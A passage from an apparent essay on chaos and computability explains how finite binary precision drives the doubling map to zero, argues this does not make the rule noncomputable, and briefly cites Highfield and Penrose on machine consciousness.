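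0.1011 → 0.011 → 0.11 → 0.1 → 0

Each doubling removes one binary digit. A computer stores only a fixed number of digits, so its sequence always ends at 0, whereas for almost every real starting number the true sequence never settles down. With a larger fixed number of digits, the computer just takes longer to reach 0.

This is a real problem for ordinary simulations, but it doesn't make the rule noncomputable, because a Turing machine can keep adding digits. If a program can work out the starting number to any accuracy, it can follow the sequence for any number of steps by starting with enough digits. Highfield himself says that Turing's results about unsolvable problems don't settle whether a machine could be conscious. Penrose had set chaos aside in 1989, when he was looking for a noncomputable process.
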